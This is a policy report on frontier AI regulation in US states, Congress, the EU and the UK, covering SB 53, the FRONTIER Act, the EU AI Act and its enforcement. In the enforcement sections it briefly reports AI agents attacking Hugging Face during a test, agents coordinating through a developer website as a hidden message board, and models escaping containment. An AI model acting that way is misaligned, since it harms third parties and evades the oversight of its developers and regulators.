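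Broadband Breakfast's account mentions no donor-funded sponsor, so the bill's failure is weak evidence about what donors' money can achieve. The bill did Fiefia no obvious political harm. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. He could introduce a similar bill in the Senate in 2027, but a president of his own party may still oppose it.

### Enforcement so far

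Only SB 53 was in force in 2026, so only California has any experience of enforcement. After the Hugging Face attack in July, the state's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The subpoena demanded information and was not a finding that OpenAI had broken SB 53 or any other law.

The attack exposes a possible gap in the statute. A developer has to report a "critical safety incident", and most parts of the definition require death, injury or catastrophic damage. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. No public account of the attack suggests that it physically hurt anyone or did $1 billion of damage.

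One part of the definition might still apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to produce it. OpenAI's agents were being tested on their hacking skills, and lawyers could argue about whether that test was also designed to make them deceive OpenAI. If legislators had not limited several categories to actual harm in September 2025, it might have been easier to tell whether OpenAI had a duty to report the attack.

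SB 53 also requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI failed to follow its own framework during the test, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, even if the attack was not a reportable incident.

California's capacity to pursue such cases depends on its budget. The Assembly analysis estimated that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, might need a few million dollars a year, and that the justice department would need at least a few hundred thousand if it hired enforcement staff. From January 2027, the emergency office will publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents. The underlying reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may learn how many incidents developers reported but not which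 developers were involved.

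## Congress, the White House and the fight over state laws

Congress could override state laws on frontier AI at any time, either by passing a valid statute that conflicts with them or by forbidding states to regulate the subject at all. Technology companies have pressed for such preemption since 2025, and prominent donor-funded safety groups have fought it. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a preemption law nor a law imposing safety duties on frontier developers.

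Both sides have found it easier to stop the other's bills than to pass their own. A bill normally has to get through a committee, pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate, survive negotiations between the two chambers and be signed by the president. If its supporters had an 80 percent chance at each of these five steps, they would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), while opponents need to stop it at only one. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which they aren't, since a popular bill tends to do well at all of them. Even so, the defenders of state laws have the advantage in the fight over preemption.

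### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 Republicans tried to use a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate, to impose a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) describes the version by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, which would have taken federal money away from states that enforced AI rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed removing the moratorium. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

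Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode, which both depend on AI safety donors, campaigned against the moratorium. So did the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, trade unions, 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and populists such as Steve Bannon. Most of these allies cared little about catastrophic risk but wanted to protect state laws on child safety, deepfakes and consumer fraud. Blackburn's own state had a law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices.

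The moratorium had more support than the lopsided vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it after his deal with Blackburn collapsed, and the result could have been close if she had kept to the deal. It is hard to say how much the donor-funded groups mattered. They opposed the moratorium before the vote, but governors and attorneys general had their own reasons to defend their states' powers, and the moratorium might well have failed even if donors had not funded any of its opponents.

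Cruz said in September that the idea was "not at all dead". Its supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

### What Executive Order 14365 can and cannot do

President Trump then acted without Congress. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws and restrict some broadband money for the states that had them. The order told other agencies to consider withholding grants, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues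 (2026) in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

A president cannot repeal a state statute. As Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, put it, "an executive order can't block states". To win a lawsuit, the task force would have to convince a judge that the state law violates the Constitution, for example by placing too heavy a burden on trade between states, or that it conflicts with a federal law. The second argument is hard to make against state frontier safety laws, because Congress has passed no frontier safety statute.

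The administration was also slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which Butler leads, replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

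Legal pressure can still work without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law that relies on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may only have hastened the change, because Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original when he signed it in 2024. Utah also gave way after the White House sent a letter opposing its HB 286. But New York and Illinois went ahead with their frontier AI laws after Trump signed the order.

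In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a national AI law. It asked Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" and opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026).

The administration's attitude to AI risk changed after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In June Trump ordered voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government improvised a licensing system with doubtful legal authority and no fair procedure for the company, and that only Congress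 could provide a proper one.

### The bargain in the Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to support a bill. Obernolte accepted federal safety duties that went beyond any state's, and Trahan accepted the preemption that industry wanted.

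The main duties applied to developers that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had annual revenue above $500 million. These developers would have had to publish a safety framework, as in California, and undergo audits every six months. Only private verifiers licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could have done the audits. The centre would have received $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Each violation of the audit rules could have cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

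Verifiers would have judged whether, with the developer's safeguards in place, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. Suppose a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be $2 billion, so a model with $5 billion of expected benefits would pass. But nobody can estimate the expected damage or benefits of a new model well, and a small change in the estimated probability of damage could reverse the result.

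Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called this the best federal framework anyone had proposed. The Illinois audit law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards, whereas a federal agency could license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. But he also found a gap in the draft, under which a developer could be fined for refusing to show an auditor its records but might not be fined for ignoring the auditor's advice.

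In exchange, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have applied general laws, such as fraud laws, and regulated how people use AI systems after release. Both the preemption and the audit rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

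Trahan's office said the draft would override California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of the state's law on marking AI-generated content. The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

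Bullock expected courts to go further. The draft's definition of development included choosing training goals, training a model and testing it before release. Courts often look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court threw out a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which the state could not do. Similarly, if a company could obey a state's chatbot rule only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the rule regulated development. Courts could therefore have struck down some child safety laws too.

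He concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block stronger laws that state legislatures might pass between 2027 and 2029. He would have supported a narrower deal in which each federal rule replaced only the state rules on the same subject.

### The campaign against Trahan

ARI's president, Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, called the preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that state laws now set a minimum standard, and that the draft would have made that minimum the most any state could require. He said states had protected families while Congress stalled, and that under the draft they would lose the power to respond to new harms from a fast-changing technology.

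A few days before the draft came out, ARI had started running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Leicht described advertisements that ignored the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. He feared that the campaign had scared off possible co-sponsors and persuaded sympathetic politicians to reject the draft without considering what it offered.

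ARI's case for keeping state powers is stronger than its advertisements. Bullock's analysis supports the claim that the draft threatened a wider set of laws than those on frontier safety, including some that protect children. But the draft preserved states' general laws and their rules on how people use AI, so the advertisements went further than its text justified when they linked it to murders and school shootings. Leicht is also right that voters in Massachusetts learned nothing from the advertisements about the federal audits they would be giving up.

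The draft had enough other opponents to fail without ARI's opposition. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists among its critics the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge. The leaders of House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. More than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove preemption from the draft, and Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans among them. Coefficient's funding of ARI does not show that Coefficient paid for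 the advertisements or chose their message.

Industry groups supported the draft because they wanted one set of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that depends on its assumptions about faster AI adoption.

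Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues more convincingly that rules can conflict. Some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can keep to do so. Such conflicts are less of a problem in frontier safety, where New York and Illinois largely copied California.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split the June draft into 11 bills, because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. They put the safety rules and the preemption in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

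- **All frontier developers**, meaning those that have trained a model above 10^26 operations, must publish a report on each new frontier model they release and notify the government of critical safety incidents.
- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, must also follow a published safety framework, register with the government and have an annual audit.
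- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also hire a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether their safeguards are adequate.

The spending test would cover heavily funded start-ups that earn too little to meet California's $500 million revenue threshold. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day, and state attorneys general could enforce the rules alongside the federal government.

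The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws provides such a power. A first order could last 45 days and a final order 90, and the secretary would need new findings to renew a final order. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so deliberately would be a crime.

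The bill's ban on state laws covered fewer subjects than the June draft's, but for longer, since it had no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reports, but could keep their rules on other subjects, including the protection of minors.

In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed some of the bill's changes but still opposed its preemption of state laws. He argued that preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for licensed verifiers would take years to develop, and states could not fill the gap in the meantime. He also objected to letting the company that would profit from a dangerous model make the first decision about releasing it. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative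 Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, argued for accepting an imperfect bill. He called AI risk a "four-alarm fire" and wanted something that could pass in the current Congress.

### Trahan's federal floor

On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published a new outline of the bill with floor preemption, meaning the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but a state that allowed 30 days would have to follow the federal deadline.

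Some state and federal rules would be harder to compare. A state might require two audits a year but let developers use unlicensed auditors, while the federal law required one audit by a licensed verifier. Somebody would have to decide which rule was more protective, and companies would probably ask the courts to do it.

Under the new outline, developers would have to meet the federal rules and still follow the strictest state's, so they would gain little in return for the new duties. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors.

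So far, safety groups have been right to expect better offers. In June they could have had federal duties in exchange for giving up all state laws on AI development. By November a leading sponsor was offering similar duties while letting stronger state laws stand. ARI's criticism may have contributed to the July changes, but the election probably had more to do with the November ones. The November offer is still an outline, and it may prove harder to pass than the June offer they rejected.

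### The AI Kill Switch Act and the White House accord

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, deals with the narrower problem of stopping a dangerous system. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut these systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

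The two bills overlap. The FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary of Commerce's orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both as introduced, it would be unclear whether Homeland Security could use its new power in the emergencies Lieu has in mind.

The White House prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on "super intelligence", which the Associated Press described as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The companies committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. It carries no penalty for going without an auditor, whereas a large developer that did so for 30 days could owe up to $30 million under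 the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger ones | Operators of systems above $100M in training costs and $500M in revenue | The six companies that signed |
| **Main duties** | Model reports, safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | Ability to shut down; incident reports | Internal controls, outside auditor and board committee |
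| **Who can stop a model** | Secretary of Commerce | Department of Homeland Security | Nobody |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1M per violation per day; $10M for breaking an emergency order | $2M a day; $20M for defying an emergency order | None |
| **Status in early December 2026** | In House committees; rewrite under way | In House Homeland Security Committee | Signed, with no legal force |

The accord could help the bills, because companies that have promised to hire outside auditors will find it harder to argue that audits are impossible. It could also give reluctant legislators a reason to wait to see whether the promises work.

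### The routes left

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Obernolte had hoped to recombine the pieces of the June draft for a House vote in December. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action on the safety bill beyond its referral to two committees. Lieu believes his bill could still pass before January. With so few days left, supporters of either bill would probably have to attach it to a bill that Congress must pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill.

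That bill is more likely to contain limits on chip exports to China. House leaders of both parties support adding them, following revelations about Nvidia's business in China. Export limits would be binding law, but they would not require anyone to test or audit a model.

In January Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House on their own, but in the Senate they will need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and more if any Democrats object.

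They also have to agree on a bill and who will write it. Trahan and Lieu are each preparing a bill that sets a federal floor. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees, the Kill Switch Act went to Homeland Security, and a separate bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been in the Education and Workforce Committee since May 2025. A special committee on AI could bring this work together. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled one out in October, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee on AI, lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December.

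Trump could veto even a bill that passes both chambers, since a federal floor that keeps stricter state laws is close to the opposite of the single standard he demanded. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Congress overrode Trump after he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal legal protections for internet companies. A safety measure inside a defence bill would therefore have a better chance than the same measure alone.

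Trump could also sign. His administration forced one model off the market in June and may want clearer legal powers to do it again, which Trump could trade for stronger preemption. Democrats and safety groups would then face a bargain similar to the one in June, but from a better negotiating position.

At a debate in Washington on 1 December, neither Butler nor Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's failed bill, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some progress but doubted it would go far, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah, and Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, so more state laws are likely while Congress argues. Continued deadlock would help groups whose main aim is to protect state laws much more than it would help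 donors who want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model.

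## The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has imposed safety duties on frontier developers, which the US Congress has not done. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has applied to any company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the European market, including American and Chinese companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules. Donor-funded groups had been asking for such duties since the early stages of the Act. Some of the same groups had close contact with the British government, but the United Kingdom has no frontier AI law.

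### How general-purpose models came into the AI Act

An EU law normally starts as a draft by the Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament and the Council, in which national governments vote, amend the draft and then negotiate a single text. The Commission's draft AI law of April 2021 regulated AI by its use. For example, it classed software for choosing job applicants as "high-risk", which would have placed strict duties on the provider. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which can write, translate or program for almost anyone.

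The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded that August with its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), which urged legislators to take account of AI's future risks. In March 2022, FLI's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) put general-purpose systems first among ten subjects, ahead of manipulation and protection for whistleblowers. FLI's main argument that May, quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022), was that companies could apply these systems to new areas much faster than the EU could pass laws, so the Act should cover them by default and their developers should share responsibility for safety.

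Suppose a small Portuguese firm builds a recruitment tool on an American language model. Under the Commission's draft, the firm would have been responsible for bias in the model, although only the American developer knew how it had trained the model and could fix it.

Many groups outside the AI safety field wanted the same change. Ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, argued for it in an October 2022 letter that FLI published, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). In April 2023, Kak and Myers West joined researchers from Mozilla and elsewhere in opposing an exemption. More than 50 people and institutions signed their brief, *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks* (2023).

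The rules changed several times before the Act became law:

| Date | Text | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission draft | None |
| November 2021 | First Council compromise | A new article, but few real duties |
| Late 2022 | Council position | Some high-risk duties, with the Commission to settle the details later |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Duties for "foundation models", including showing how they had dealt with foreseeable risks |
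| October 2023 | Proposal during the final negotiations | Outside vetting and independent audits for "very capable" models |
| 2024 | Final Act | Documentation and copyright duties for all; safety duties for models with "systemic risk" |

The first compromise did not satisfy FLI. In *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022), Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Uuk of FLI objected that it still failed to address the harms these systems could cause. ChatGPT's public release in November 2022 then made the subject hard to postpone. In March 2023 the two members of Parliament leading work on the Act proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, but Parliament settled on a milder version in June.

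FLI continued its advocacy during the final negotiations. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) argued that the future of European AI would depend on investment in computing power, data and talent rather than on regulation. The Future Society, a donor-funded think tank, supplied a market analysis estimating that only about ten companies would fall into the tier for "very capable" models. Negotiators could use that figure to answer the claim that the rules would burden every start-up in Europe.

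### What companies and three governments wanted

Technology companies mostly wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) draws on documents that the group obtained through freedom of information requests. In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission that the law should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". It later asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material.

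Google also wanted negotiators to reject the top tier, which it compared to regulating how a manufacturer builds a car instead of crash-testing it. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. The table was what Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy, on a scale few charities could match. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would leave Europe if it could not comply, but later withdrew the threat.

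Companies had far more meetings with officials than civil society groups did:

| Measure | Companies and trade associations | Civil society | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings on AI with members of Parliament, 2023 | 185 | About one in ten | 277 |
| Meetings on AI with senior Commission officials, 2023 | 84 | 12 | 97 |

The technology industry's declared lobbying budgets rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. The figures come from the EU's Transparency Register, where organisations report their own spending, and they cover every subject the industry lobbies on. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and its *Big Tech’s last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act* (2023) called for the EU to restrict big technology companies' access to EU institutions.

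The group's meeting counts come from public records, so others can check them. Its conclusions need more caution, because it wrote in November 2023 that the companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing the rules that foundation models needed, and negotiators agreed on binding rules a few weeks later. The group is not allied with AI safety donors, and it argued that talk of existential risk gave companies access to politicians and distracted attention from the harm AI was already doing.

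The most dangerous opposition came late, when France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models in November 2023 and proposed codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. France hoped that Mistral, a Paris start-up that had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, would become a European rival to OpenAI. One of Mistral's main investors was Eric Schmidt, who now also funds AI safety research. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, called the rules "counterproductive" and helped to organise a critical letter from 150 European companies. Germany had its own start-up, Aleph Alpha, and its economy minister, Robert Habeck, wanted "innovation-friendly regulation", according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

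The three countries have almost half of the EU's population, but they needed at least one more government to block the law in the Council. Parliament also had to agree to any text, so the Council and Parliament had to negotiate. They reached a deal in December 2023.

The deal gave both sides something. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it works, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, normally those above the 10^25 compute threshold, must also assess and reduce risks, test the models, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. Companies failed to stop the training-content summary or the extra duties for models with systemic risk, but the Act does not require the regular independent audits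 that negotiators had discussed in October.

FLI can reasonably claim to have influenced these rules, because it asked for duties on developers before the Council or Parliament adopted them. Those duties are now enforceable. It is much harder to show that the EU would have left them out without FLI. Digital rights groups were asking for the same thing, and after ChatGPT's release it would have been odd to pass a large AI law that ignored the best-known AI product. Donors probably helped most before the release, when they paid for staff to work on a subject that few legislators had noticed.

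### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but does not specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, provides that detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission by other means that it does.

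| Duty in the Act | Procedure in the Code |
|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Write a safety framework that sets risk levels in advance and the safeguards for each |
| Test the model | Test for specified risks, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as the company's own staff |
| Keep documentation | Send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks before release |
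| Report serious incidents without undue delay | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Protect the model | Choose the kinds of attacker it must withstand and build security to match |

If a model seriously disrupts a power grid, for example, its developer has two days to send a first report. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model and ten days for a death.

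Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants commented. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung, a lead author of the 2023 paper that proposed compute thresholds for frontier AI, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance. He worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded. Anderljung came closer to drafting binding rules than donor-funded researchers did in most of the American cases, but he was one of 13 experts, and the AI Office had to find the finished text adequate.

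The drafters published three drafts of the Code between November 2024 and March 2025. In early 2025 Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the US government's mission to the EU also objected to the Code in a letter to the Commission. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, concluded that big companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting.

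The third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks every signatory had to assess to an optional list. The final Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over them. Safety donors therefore got more of what they wanted from the Code than donors concerned with present harms did. Companies may simply have found discrimination more expensive to address, since it could affect almost every use of a model.

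OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A later change also favoured the safety agenda. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but the EU did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) argued that the Commission's original proposal reflected companies' lobbying and that the Trump administration had helped the companies.

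### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore owe €600 million, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

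The Commission started with requests for information, which can lead to an inspection or a formal investigation. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which may be when the news became public. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in Europe, so it is more likely to know when they received the requests.

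Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about 20 others had received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. A false or incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine.

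In September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, after researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been using a German developer website as a message board. The researchers counted 3,103 agents and 14,666 edits between May and July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had been filing reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A panel of independent scientists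 helped write the questions, which covered every case in which a model had escaped containment and what the companies had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026).

By early December the Commission had announced no formal investigation or fine. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the two companies' cases as a test of the new rules, and some press accounts called the requests for information an investigation. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, saying that such requests come first and that investigations are possible later.

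The cases also raise the legal question of whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test, and lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to this kind of testing, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the lawyers are right, developers would have few duties under the Act at the stage when their agents did the most damage in 2026. This is close to the exemption Microsoft requested in 2023, although the research exemption has other purposes, such as protecting university scientists.

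### The British summit and the AI Safety Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government decided in March 2023 to rely on existing regulators rather than write a new AI law. That summer it set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million to build technical expertise. The advisers appointed in September included Bengio and Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center depended on AI safety donors. The taskforce also worked with Christiano's organisation and the Center for AI Safety.

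In November the government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its guest list included Open Philanthropy, FLI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, but also organisations more concerned with present harms, such as the AI Now Institute and Mozilla. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

The institute is the main lasting result of this access. Its budget is roughly eight times that of its American equivalent, which has about $10 million a year, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026). It also influences what ministers worry about. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the institute believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

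Donor-linked experts had argued for government testing of frontier models before the institute existed, and several of them helped to shape it. Sunak's interest in AI and his wish for a British diplomatic success might have produced something similar without them. Their proposal for testing did not become binding law, since companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily and no statute lets it stop a release.

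### ControlAI's bill

Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models before it won the 2024 election, but no bill ever appeared. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, spent the following years meeting members of Parliament one by one. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported its call for binding regulation.

The group then drafted its own bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. The bill would ban the development and use of superintelligence and let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and systems that could lead to it. It would also require Britain to seek an international ban, according to *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* by Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI. Miotti says the group has also shared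 a draft with US congressional offices of both parties. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British bill to a similar effort in Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban.

Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. Regulators could not easily test for this before a developer trained such a system, so they would have to rely on the controls on precursors, which require someone to decide which chips, data or models count as precursors.

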